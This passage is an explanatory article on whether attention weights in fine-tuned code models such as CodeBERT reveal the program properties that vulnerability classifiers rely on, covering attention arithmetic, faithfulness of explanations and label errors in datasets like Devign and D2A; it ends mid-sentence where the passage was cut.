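# Whether attention weights in fine-tuned code models reveal the program properties a classifier relies on

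## Code classifiers, attention weights and program analysis

A code classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to source code. In vulnerability detection, it labels code "vulnerable" if it has a defect that someone can exploit to harm the program's users or the system it runs on, and "safe" otherwise. In clone detection, it predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In authorship attribution, it predicts which programmer most likely wrote the code. Many of these classifiers are transformers, which are neural networks built around an operation called attention. A transformer reads code as a sequence of tokens (words, symbols and fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It updates these vectors repeatedly, each time mixing information from other tokens into each token's vector. The attention weights are the proportions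 in which it mixes that information.

Attention weights are a popular way to study what a classifier has learned because anyone with a copy of the model can read them for any input. Researchers measure how much the weights overlap with facts from program analysis of the same code, such as which statement last set a variable. High weight on the statement that causes a bug could mean that the classifier uses that statement to find the bug, but whether it does depends on how the model is built. A small C function is enough to illustrate the model's parts.

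```c
1  void greet(char *name) {
2      char buf[16];
3      printf("%zu\n", strlen(name));
4      strcpy(buf, name);
5  }
```

Line 2 reserves a 16-byte buffer. Line 4 copies the caller's string into it with `strcpy`, a standard C function that keeps copying until it reaches the zero byte at the end of the string, however small the destination. A string of 15 characters and its zero byte just fit. Anything longer overwrites the memory past the end of the buffer, which is a buffer overflow. Line 3 prints the string's length but doesn't check it, so it has no effect on the overflow.

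A classifier could label `greet` vulnerable for good or bad reasons. In *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) describe three hypothetical models applied to a similar snippet. Model A relies on an unrelated `printf`. Model B detects that the code allocates a buffer and then accesses it, but not whether the access stays in bounds. Model C tracks the buffer's size along the path to the access. All three would label `greet` correctly, but if a length check were added before the copy, only model C would change its answer to "safe". Because accuracy on functions like the original cannot distinguish these models, researchers are interested in examining their internals.

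### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers usually build such a classifier in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses a large body of unlabelled code and a task whose answers come from the code itself. CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) has 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and learned from two such tasks. In one, the training procedure hides 15% of the tokens and the model has to restore them. If it hides `name` on line 4 of `greet`, the model can use the rest of the function to guess the missing token. In the other, simple statistical generators replace some tokens with plausible alternatives, and the model marks every position as original or replaced. The training data held 2.1 million functions paired with their documentation and 6.4 million without, in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. It did not include C, although most vulnerability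 datasets consist of C and C++.

Two later models are pretrained differently. UniXcoder also learns from code comments and from the abstract syntax tree, the tree of grammatical parts into which a parser divides a program. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) flatten the tree into a sequence so that a transformer can process it. Because this makes the input about 70% longer, they leave the tree out during fine-tuning and supply only its leaves, which are the code itself. Any trace of syntax in a UniXcoder classifier's attention therefore comes from what the model learned before fine-tuning. CodeT5 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also learns to tell which tokens are identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, and to recover them when they are hidden. It has an encoder, which turns code into vectors, and a decoder, which generates text from them. *CodeT5-RNN* (2026)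 reports 12 layers for each.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, Steenhoek and colleagues load the pre-trained parameters, replace the layer that predicted hidden tokens with a classification layer, and train the resulting model on a smaller set of functions labelled vulnerable or not. This training also changes the parameters that produce the attention weights. The classifier is therefore a different network from pre-trained CodeBERT, even if both go by that name, and a finding about attention in the pre-trained model may not hold for the classifier.

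Before any of this a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces. The usual method is byte pair encoding, which, as Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, starts from single characters and merges those that often occur together. Common words survive whole and rare ones fall into fragments. The exact cuts depend on the vocabulary, but `greet` might come out like this:

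> *summary token* · `void` · `greet` · `(` · `char` · `*` · `name` · `)` · … · `str` · `cpy` · `(` · `buf` · `,` · `name` · `);` · `}` · *end marker*

The summary token at the front does not correspond to any part of the program. Its input vector is the same for every function, so any information about `greet` in its last-layer vector came through attention. Feng and colleagues treat this final vector as the representation of the whole sequence. In a vulnerability classifier of this design, the classification layer converts that single vector of 768 numbers into a probability for each label.

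For clone detection, Guo and colleagues instead average the final vectors of all the tokens in each function and measure how close the two averages are. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) fine-tunes a 220-million-parameter CodeT5 and keeps only the encoder. These design choices affect which attention weights lie closest to the output. In the CodeBERT classifier they are the summary token's weights, which have no special role in a model that averages over all tokens.

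### How a head computes attention weights

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which do the same kind of computation side by side with different learned parameters. Each head multiplies the current vector of every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query and key serve to set the weights. To update `strcpy`, the head compares the query of `strcpy` with the key of every token in the input, and a close match gives a large weight. The value is the content that a token contributes to the mix once the weights are set. With the vectors of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, one row per token, the whole operation is

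Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every pair of tokens, QKᵀ contains one number, computed by multiplying the query of one token entry by entry with the key of the other and adding the results. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers from growing with the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total for the row, so every weight is positive and each row sums to one.

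Definitions of d differ between papers. Guo and colleagues define it as the length of the vectors within one head. Steenhoek and colleagues describe it as the length of the model's full hidden vector, as do Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) in *What Do They Capture?*. For a model with 768 numbers per token and 12 heads, d is 64 under the first definition and 768 under the second, so the divisor √d is 8 or about 28. CodeBERT and UniXcoder divide by 8. The larger divisor would make the weights much more even, so anyone who recomputes them from the formula needs the right one.

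To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the input has only three tokens, `strcpy`, `buf` and `name`, and the tokeniser leaves `strcpy` whole. Queries and keys have four numbers each, so √d is 2. Let the query of `strcpy` be (2, 0, 1, 0). With invented keys, its row of weights is as follows.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
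| `buf` | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| `name` | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head's output for `strcpy` is 0.09 times the value vector of `strcpy`, plus 0.67 times that of `buf`, plus 0.24 times that of `name`. The usual description, that `strcpy` "attends" mostly to `buf`, means only that `buf` has most of the weight in this sum.

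Because every row of the table sums to one, a weight is a share and has no absolute size. A token's weights must still sum to one when nothing in the input is useful for it. An even share is one third with three tokens and about 0.002 with 512, the input length that Steenhoek and colleagues use, so a weight of 0.05 is small in the first case and about 25 times the even share in the second. The columns have no fixed total, so the weights that a token receives can add up to almost nothing or to far more than one. People usually mean this column total when they say that a model "focuses on" a token.

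The layer joins the outputs of its heads, passes them through another small network, and sends the result to the next layer, where new heads start from the updated vectors. CodeBERT and UniXcoder have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single input yields 144 tables of weights. For `greet`, with about 40 tokens, each table has 1,600 entries and the full set has 230,400. For an input of 512 tokens, the full set has 37.7 million. In an encoder, every token can draw on those before and after it, whereas in a decoder a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so about half of each table is zero. There are too many weights to compare directly with a bug report, so every study has to pick certain heads, average over them or set a threshold, and its result depends partly on that choice.

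### What program analysis establishes about the same function

Static analysis works out a program's properties from its text, whereas dynamic testing runs the program and observes what happens. A dynamic test of `greet` would call it with longer and longer names until memory errors appeared. Researchers compare attention weights with facts about the program that come almost entirely from static analysis, which can tie each fact to particular tokens or lines.

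The abstract syntax tree (AST) is the simplest of these. For `greet` it looks roughly like this:

```
function greet
├── parameters: name
└── body
    ├── declaration: buf, 16 bytes
    ├── call: printf
    │   └── arguments: "%zu\n", strlen(name)
    └── call: strcpy
        └── arguments: buf, name
```

On line 4, `buf` and `name` have the same parent, the argument list of `strcpy`. The `name` on line 3 is the same variable but is in another branch, below `printf`. The tree therefore shows which tokens belong together grammatically, but shows little about where values come from or go to.

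A data-flow graph links each use of a variable to the places its value came from. In `greet`, the uses of `name` on lines 3 and 4 both link back to the parameter on line 1, and after the copy, the contents of `buf` link back to `name`. These links often join tokens that are far apart in the text. Wan and colleagues also study GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT whose pre-training includes the data flow among variables.

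Control flow is the order in which statements can run. In `greet`, lines 2, 3 and 4 run in sequence. If a programmer puts `if (strlen(name) < sizeof buf)` in front of the copy, line 4 runs on only one branch and the overflow cannot happen. The repaired function still calls `strcpy`, and its data-flow graph still links `name` to `buf`. To tell it from the original, an analysis has to combine the branch condition with the size of the buffer, rather than just detect a dangerous function name.

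Practical tools stop short of this to different degrees. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes rule-based analysers such as Semgrep and CodeQL, which use syntax trees and data flow to find code that matches a known bad pattern. These tools are fast and their reports are easy to explain, but they do not determine whether an attacker can reach or exploit the code they flag. The text of `greet` does not show this either, because nothing overflows if every caller passes a fixed five-letter string. A classifier that receives one function at a time does not have this information about the callers, and neither does the person who labels that function.

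### Datasets, and how good the classifiers are

Five datasets of C and C++ functions recur in the research. The figures for the first four come from Steenhoek and colleagues. The figures for PrimeVul come from *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) and cover the dataset's 4,704 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and a benign version of it.

| Dataset | Functions | Vulnerable | Origin of the examples |
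|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 5,239 | 53.35% | Reports of the static analyser Infer, compared before and after a fix |
| Devign | 27,318 | 45.61% | Filtered code changes, then manual review |
| Big-Vul | 188,636 | 5.78% | A public database of known vulnerabilities |
| ReVeal | 22,734 | 9.85% | Bug records of Chrome and Debian |
| PrimeVul (pairs) | 9,408 | 50% | Vulnerable functions matched with benign versions |

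The labels contain errors, and some sets have many. The shares in the third column also affect how to interpret a score. On Big-Vul, a rule that calls every function safe is right 94% of the time, so researchers prefer the F1 score, which combines the fraction of alarms that are correct with the fraction of vulnerable functions found. Steenhoek and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on four of the datasets and obtained F1 scores of 66.76 on D2A, 56.90 on Devign, 40.65 on Big-Vul and 42.69 on ReVeal. If the test portions have the same mix as the whole sets, a rule that calls every function vulnerable would score about 70, 63, 11 and 18, respectively. The classifier has clearly learned something that predicts the label on Big-Vul and ReVeal. Its F1 scores on D2A and Devign do not show this, so researchers who study its attention there may be looking for knowledge of bugs in a model that has little.

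Small fine-tuned classifiers are no longer the strongest vulnerability detectors. General models that run tools and explore the surrounding code now find many real bugs. De Wachter and colleagues cite a single OpenAI run that validated and patched 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and Lbath and Amini describe fine-tuned detectors as considerably less accurate than such agents. Single functions are still hard to classify. On PrimeVul, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the best agent in Lbath and Amini's own tests reached 59.2%, and a small classifier trained on a large model's internal vectors reached 60.0%.

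Researchers still use the older models as baselines. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) compares its system with CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and calls UniXcoder competitive among code models on PrimeVul. These older models are also convenient to study because their parameters are public and they run on modest hardware. Models offered only as online services do not normally expose their attention weights.

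## From attending to relying: the argument and its four premises

Most researchers who examine a classifier's attention weights want to know which features of the code the label depends on. Inferring this from the weights involves four claims that are easy to confuse with one another.

- A classifier *attends* to a token if a head gives that token a large weight.
- It *encodes* a property if its internal vectors carry information about the property, so that someone with access to the vectors could recover it.
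- It *relies* on a property if changing the property, with the rest of the code held fixed, changes its output.
- It *reasons* with a property if it combines the property with other facts as an analyst would, for example by comparing the size of a buffer with the length of a string.

Each of the first three premises can hold while the next one fails. In the worked example, the head that updates `strcpy` gives `buf` a weight of 0.67. Suppose the vector of `buf` records that it is a character array but not its length, and no other head supplies the length. The updated vector of `strcpy` is then the same for a 16-byte buffer and a 1,600-byte one, so the classifier attends to the buffer without encoding its size.

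It is just as easy to construct a model that encodes a property without relying on it. Pre-training fills the vectors with information that helps to guess hidden tokens, such as whether the programmer writes variable names in English. If the classification layer multiplies that part of the summary vector by zero, the information is present but doesn't affect the label. Researchers usually detect encoding with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a property from the vectors. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but as Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Amnesic Probing*, this is not evidence for or against the model using that information.

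Other researchers divide the gap between encoding and relying more finely. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the task, its format may suit later stages of processing, and those stages may actually use it. The first three can be true of a state that has no effect on behaviour. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, study models that predict the result of running code. They distinguish Availability, where an outside probe can read the correct answer from a layer's vector, from Readiness, where the model's own remaining layers can decode it.

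### Three imagined detectors

Steenhoek and colleagues illustrate relying without reasoning with three hypothetical models. Their snippet allocates a buffer with `char buf[10];`, harmlessly prints its size with `printf`, and then accesses `buf[11]`, which is out of bounds because the valid positions run from 0 to 9. Model A relies on the `printf`, model B on an allocation and an access, and model C on the buffer's size along the path. If each worked exactly as described, they would respond to small edits as follows.

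| Edit to the snippet | Correct label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Delete the `printf` line | vulnerable | safe | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Change `buf[11]` to `buf[5]` | safe | vulnerable | vulnerable | safe |
| Delete the access | safe | vulnerable | safe | safe |

Model B relies on something relevant to the bug, since deleting the access changes its answer. But unlike an analyst, it never compares the index with the size. Models B and C take their information from the same two lines, so their attention weights could look identical. Evidence about which lines a classifier attends to may therefore help distinguish model A from the other two, but it cannot distinguish B from C.

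The table also shows why reliance is a causal matter, because each row after the first is an experiment. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) compare such experiments to using a debugger in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* A programmer pauses a program on two different inputs, copies a variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first continue. If the first run now produces the second run's output, the variable controls the output. Reading attention weights is more like watching the variable during a single run.

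### The argument, and the best case for it

Steenhoek and colleagues set out the step from weights to knowledge of bugs quite openly. If a layer has a high attention score between two tokens, they conclude that the model has learned that the tokens matter to each other. If one of those tokens is in code that program analysis marks as relevant to the bug, they count this as evidence that the model has learned part of what makes the code faulty. They also caution that attention scores show only correlation. To get from a measured overlap to reliance, the argument needs four premises:

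1. The weights show which tokens' information the model takes up.
2. The information that the model takes up changes the class score, the number from which the classifier computes its probability of "vulnerable".
3. The tokens that program analysis marks stand for the program property in question.
4. The overlap between attended and marked tokens exceeds what chance, position or token frequency would give.

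If all four premises are true, it is reasonable to conclude that the classifier relies on the property, but they do not strictly prove it.

There is a good case for starting from attention. The weights are part of the computation that produces the label. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) calls attention naturally interpretable because each weight has a clear meaning. Attribution methods, by contrast, estimate each token's contribution afterwards. One of them, integrated gradients, requires the researcher to choose a baseline input, such as vectors of zeros, to compare with the real one. Reading the weights in a given head requires no baseline.

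The design of the CodeBERT classifier strengthens this case. The summary token's vector gets all its information about the code through attention, so a token that received zero weight from every other token, in every head of every layer, could not affect the label. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a token whose weights are tiny throughout can have much influence only if its vectors are unusually large.

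Critics of the idea that attention explains language models' predictions had substituted other attention weights and obtained nearly the same predictions. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply that the weights are not arbitrary, because training adjusts the part of the network that computes them together with everything else. They argue that even if other weights produce nearly the same predictions, the actual ones still provide *an* explanation, if not *the* explanation. However, the networks in question had a single attention layer just before the output. In a code classifier with 144 heads over 12 layers, most weights are many steps away from the label, so the reply applies only in part. It also mainly supports the first premise and leaves the other three open.

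### How each premise can fail

The weights alone are not enough to support even the first premise. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that each weight multiplies a transformed version of the token's vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing. Suppose that in the `strcpy` example the transformed vectors have the following lengths.

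| Token | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| `buf` | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| `name` | 0.24 | 5.0 | 1.20 |

`buf` has nearly three times the weight of `name` but contributes about an eighteenth as much. The other premises can all be true here. The head's output may drive the class score, the analysis may correctly mark `buf` as the buffer at risk, and the weight on `buf` may be well above chance. A researcher who reads only the weights will conclude that the classifier uses what `buf` contributes, even though nearly all of the contribution comes from `name`.

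The premise can fail in a second way in the deeper layers. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, object that weights describe a single point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other tokens. For example, an early layer might copy information about `printf` into the vector at the position of `strcpy`, and in the last layer the summary token might give this position a weight of 0.8. The weights would highlight the dangerous call, but the information reaching the output would be about a print statement. Model A could produce this pattern. Bastings and Filippova therefore recommend methods that follow the whole path from input to prediction.

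Information can also reach the summary vector without affecting the label. Yu and Ha (2026) make the general point in *Warranted Attention* that a high weight gives the proportion the model reads from an item, but whether the item supports the prediction also depends on the direction of its value vector, the other items and the later parts of the network. Suppose two heads in the last layer both read the fact that `greet` calls `strcpy`. One raises the class score by 1.5 and the other lowers it by 1.5. The weights correctly show what the heads read, the marked call is the right one, and the overlap is not accidental. But if a programmer replaces `strcpy` with a copy that respects the buffer's size, both effects disappear and the score does not change. To detect this, a researcher has to change something and measure the score. The score is a better measure than the label because a fall in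 the probability of "vulnerable" from 0.93 to 0.71 is a real effect that leaves the label unchanged.

The third premise concerns the marks, and it can fail even if the model's internals are fully understood. Program analysis often marks a *potentially vulnerable statement*, a statement of a kind in which a bug can show itself, such as any call to `strcpy`, whether or not it is faulty. In some projects, the oldest files might use `strcpy` and also contain most of the known bugs. A classifier trained on such a project could learn that the name `strcpy` signals old code. It would take up information from the marked token, its score would depend on that information, and the overlap would be far above chance. But the researcher is interested in a different property, an unchecked copy into a buffer that may be too small. If a programmer added a length check to `greet`, the overflow would be gone,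 but the classifier would still label the code vulnerable because the name remains. If the programmer instead replaced the call with a hand-written loop that copies up to the zero byte, the classifier would switch to "safe" even though the code could still overflow.

For the fourth premise, consider a simpler property that the marks capture exactly, whether the function calls `strcpy`. Suppose one head always takes information from the last statement before the closing brace, and the class score rises if that statement is a call with two arguments. In `greet`, the last statement is `strcpy(buf, name)`, so the head's attention falls entirely on the marked tokens. The weights are accurate, the information changes the score, and the marks are correct, but the attention overlaps with the marks because of the call's position. Replacing `strcpy(buf, name)` with a harmless `compare(buf, name)` would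 not change the score.

Frequency can have the same effect, since a head that favours brackets and commas will overlap with any marked call. So can the number of marked tokens. If the analysis marks 40 of a function's 100 tokens, 40 tokens drawn at random will include 16 marked ones on average. Some grammatical relations in English usually hold between neighbouring words, so Clark and colleagues control for position by comparing each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. This premise is the only one that a researcher can check with just the weights and the marked code. The others require the value vectors, or changes to the model or the program.

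### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

A picture of `greet` with `strcpy` highlighted looks right to a programmer, so it is easy to accept the argument without checking its premises. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For model A, a picture that highlights the out-of-bounds access is plausible but unfaithful. A picture that highlights `printf` is faithful, though a programmer would take it for a mistake.

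Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, because these describe what the model *should* have done, and a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Facts from program analysis raise the same problem, even though a tool computes them, because they describe the program and are what an analyst would look for. Overlap with them therefore measures plausibility until someone has established the four premises. A faithful explanation of a bad classifier should align poorly with these facts. For example, when model A labels a correct function vulnerable because it prints something, a faithful explanation will overlap very little with the code an analyst would examine.

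An explanation can also be useful to people without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model works.

They also point out that every explanation that assigns a score to each token, including an attention map, assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. Buffer overflows fit this assumption badly. The bug in the snippet with `buf[11]` lies in the relation between the 10 and the 11, neither of which is a fault on its own. A map that gives both numbers a high score could come from a model that compares them or from one that only detects their presence.

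Attention weights can still be useful as evidence. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat them as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be completely faithful, since it approximates the model and so leaves something out. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. An attention map might then be a fair guide to a classifier's decisions on short functions with a single buffer but a poor guide to its decisions on long ones.

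## Program facts and the scores that compare attention with them

To compare attention with a program fact, researchers must mark the code that the fact concerns and choose a formula for how much attention overlaps with it. They use five kinds of mark: tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree, data-flow links, potentially vulnerable statements, bug paths from the static analyser Infer, and lines changed by a security fix. Tools extract syntax and data flow with few errors, but the marks meant to locate bugs are much less reliable.

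### Syntax and data flow

Wan and colleagues parse the code and treat two tokens as related if they have the same parent in the abstract syntax tree. They exclude pairs of adjacent tokens, which a head could link by position alone. In `strcpy(buf, name)`, the two arguments are related, but `strcpy` and `buf` are not, because the arguments are one level further down the tree. The weight of 0.67 from `strcpy` to `buf` in the earlier worked example therefore counts as a miss.

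Parsers rarely make mistakes on valid code, so the weak point is how a syntactic relation is defined. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Python lines `if var1:` and `if var1 == var2:`. In the syntax tree, `if` and `var1` share a parent in the first line but not in the second, where the comparison has its own node. A programmer would see much the same relation in both. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses directed links, such as from a function's name to its arguments or from an `if` to its `else`, and distinguishes 43 types in Python and 39 in Java. A link from `strcpy` to `buf` would count under this definition.

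For data flow, Anand and colleagues use the method of *GraphCodeBERT* (2020), in which the nodes of the data-flow graph are variables. They distinguish between values that come from another variable and values computed from one. Keywords, brackets and operators have no edges, so the graph covers only some of the tokens. The graph also depends on the information the extraction tool has about the functions that the code calls. The text of `greet` does not show that `strcpy` writes to its first argument, so a tool that follows only assignments would miss the link from `name` to `buf` that matters for the overflow.

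### Potentially vulnerable statements

Steenhoek and colleagues compiled a list of C operations where bugs commonly appear. Any statement that contains one of these operations is a potentially vulnerable statement (PVS).

| Type of bug | Operations on the list |
|---|---|
| Memory leak | `malloc`, `calloc`, `realloc` and their variants |
| Double free, use after free, memory leak | `free` and its variants |
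| Buffer overflow | `gets`, `puts`, `scanf`, `sprintf`, `strcpy`, `strncpy`, `strlen`, `strcat`, `strncat`, array indexing |
| Use of a null pointer | `*ptr`, `ptr->field` |
| Integer overflow or underflow | addition, subtraction, multiplication |
| Division by zero | division, remainder |

Their tool finds these operations in the syntax tree and marks every leaf below the statement. Most C code does arithmetic and follows pointers, so the tool marks many leaves. In D2A, vulnerable functions average 111.1 PVS and non-vulnerable ones 111.4. In Big-Vul, the averages are 146.2 and 50.3, though part of that gap may arise just because the vulnerable functions are longer.

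In `greet`, the list marks line 4 for `strcpy`, but it also marks line 3, which is harmless, for `strlen`. If the mark covers the whole statement, as the definition suggests, it includes `printf`. The imagined model A, which relies on a `printf`, would then appear to attend to vulnerable code.

The list also omits `memcpy`, which copies a given number of bytes and can overflow a buffer just as `strcpy` can. Pintore and colleagues found `memcpy` in 766 of 10,018 vulnerable Devign functions and `strcpy` in only 36. Some of those `memcpy` calls will still get a mark because their arguments contain an addition or a pointer access. Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be missing calls and regard PVS as a starting point for a more precise analysis.

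### Buggy paths from Infer

Infer reports each suspected bug with a trace, a list of the steps that lead to it. *D2A* (Zheng, Pujar and colleagues, 2021) includes a report about OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Its trace starts at the beginning of a function on line 377, continues to line 382, where a pointer gets its value, and reaches line 385, where the code uses the pointer although it may be null. Steenhoek and colleagues mark all the code on the lines in such a trace and call it a buggy path. Unlike a PVS, a buggy path connects the place where a bug appears with the steps that lead to it.

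The path is reliable only if the report is correct, and most reports are false alarms. Analysers for large programs often ignore branch conditions and assume that every path can run, so they may warn about code that a check already protects. Zheng and colleagues had eight developers review 166 of Infer's reports on OpenSSL, and the developers confirmed 13 (7.8%). All 101 reports of uninitialised variables were wrong.

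To get better labels for their D2A dataset, Zheng and colleagues ran Infer on versions of each project before and after a likely bug-fixing commit (a recorded set of changes to a project). If a report disappeared after the commit, they treated it as a real bug. In a manual check of 57 examples, 53% of the labels were correct. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) reports a lower figure, with two raters accepting 28.6% of 70 sampled D2A labels. Over 97% of the Infer warnings in the dataset belonged to the tool's lowest reliability class.

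Using Infer's paths as the standard has two further problems. Infer follows bugs across function boundaries, but the classifiers receive one function at a time, so the cause of a bug may lie outside their input. The D2A functions that Steenhoek and colleagues use also have an average of 5.29 overlapping paths each. Steenhoek and colleagues score each path as a separate bug, so a classifier that attended perfectly to one path would still lose points on the others. They defend the standard by arguing that D2A's labels come from the same Infer reports, so training strongly encourages a model to use the paths even where Infer is wrong.

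### Lines changed by a security fix

Many datasets start from commits that fix a vulnerability. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these datasets usually label the code before the fix as vulnerable and the code after it as secure. Big-Vul also flags the faulty lines, which Pintore and colleagues use as ground truth. Devign does not flag lines, so Pintore and colleagues fine-tune models on Devign but test them on Big-Vul.

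The lines that a programmer changes to fix a bug are not always the faulty ones. There are at least three ways to remove the overflow from `greet`. A programmer could make the buffer long enough for the string, which changes line 2, replace `strcpy` with a copy limited to the buffer's size, which changes line 4, or insert a length check before the copy, which changes no existing line. Which lines are marked therefore depends on the fix the programmer chooses, even though the bug is the same.

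Commits also contain changes that fix nothing. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* cites one that only replaces a constant with an equivalent name. Other changes follow from the fix. If a programmer adds a buffer-size parameter to one function, for example, every function that calls it has to change as well. Some newer datasets try to filter these changes out. CleanVul uses a language model to score how likely each change is to fix a vulnerability, from 0 to 4.

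Long functions cause another problem. Of the 1,055 vulnerable functions that Pintore and colleagues use for alignment, 426 exceed the models' limit of 510 code tokens. The model doesn't process the rest of the function, so a marked line there can't receive any attention.

### Wrong labels in Devign

The Devign team searched for commits with security-related keywords, had people check the results, and labelled every function that an accepted commit changed as vulnerable. Three groups have since re-examined samples of these functions. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* contains the most lenient review. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on functions from three datasets. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, had three people vote on each function.

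| Review | Devign functions checked | Correct in Devign | Correct in Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* | 70 | 80% | 54.3% |
| *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* | 100 | 47% | 39% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 | 24% | 25% (from an earlier study) |

Sampling error cannot explain the range. The 95% margins for Devign are roughly 9, 10 and 12 percentage points, so the three intervals don't overlap. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* offers two explanations for its gap with the 80% figure. The first, that the earlier reviewers also counted functions labelled secure, is wrong, because they checked only functions labelled vulnerable. The second is more convincing. The earlier reviewers accepted any function whose changes were relevant to the reported vulnerability, and they also accepted unclear cases, such as callers of a faulty function. The researchers in *Top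 Score on the Wrong Exam* accepted only the function that was the source of the problem. Ding and colleagues also rejected functions if the vulnerability was spread over several of them.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* gives reasons for 50 wrong Devign labels. In 27 cases the commit did not fix a vulnerability, in 19 the function changed only because of a fix elsewhere, and in 4 the change was unrelated. Most of the functions labeled vulnerable in Devign are not vulnerable by the two stricter standards.

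These errors affect the comparisons differently. The PVS marks stay the same because they don't depend on the label. The classifier, however, learns to call harmless functions vulnerable, and it may attend to features that predict the label but not the bug. The errors also directly affect lines marked from fixes, because if a function has no bug, its marked line is only a line that someone edited. A perfect detector would call that function safe, and Pintore and colleagues would score its alignment as zero.

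The difficulty remains even when the labels are correct. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* confirmed 151 vulnerable functions in the three datasets, and recognising the vulnerability required information from outside the function in every case. Of the 47 from Devign, 22 depended on the function's arguments, as the overflow in `greet` does, 20 on other functions and 5 on global variables.

### From attention tables to tokens and lines

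To reduce a classifier's 144 tables of weights to one score, researchers first have to merge the fragments of each name, because `str` and `cpy` are separate tokens for the model but one leaf in the tree. Wan and colleagues, Anand and colleagues and Steenhoek and colleagues all average the fragments' weights. If a token gives 0.10 of its attention to `str` and 0.30 to `cpy`, the average is 0.20, although the whole name received 0.40. Compared with brackets and keywords, averaging therefore understates the attention to long or unusual names, which the tokeniser cuts into several pieces. Averaging works well for the attention that a word gives out, because the average of several rows still sums to one.

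The summary token at the start of the input is not part of the syntax tree, so scores based on pairs of code tokens leave it out. In a CodeBERT classifier, these scores therefore ignore the last-layer attention weights that feed most directly into the predicted label.

Researchers also handle heads and layers differently. Wan and colleagues score each head separately and highlight the best one in each layer. Anand and colleagues also select the best head per layer, but with a different score. Pintore and colleagues sum attention over the heads of a single layer, either the last or the first, which they include because LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, uses it to flag suspicious lines. Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, try both the mean and the maximum over all heads and layers. If one head gives a pair of tokens a weight of 0.8 and the other 143 give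 it zero, the maximum is 0.8 and the mean is 0.006. Taking the mean therefore hides a specialised head, but the maximum can come from a head that has no effect on the label.

The next step is to go from pairs of tokens to single tokens. The table below repeats the `strcpy` row from the earlier example and adds invented rows for the other two tokens.

| Token being updated | Weight on `strcpy` | Weight on `buf` | Weight on `name` | Given out |
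|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| `buf` | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| `name` | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Received** | 0.24 | 1.02 | 1.74 | 3.00 |

Every token's outgoing attention sums to 1.00, so this total cannot rank tokens. The attention a token receives varies, and in this example `name` receives the most and `strcpy` the least.

The formula printed by Pintore and colleagues for the relevance of token *i* adds up the wrong one of these:

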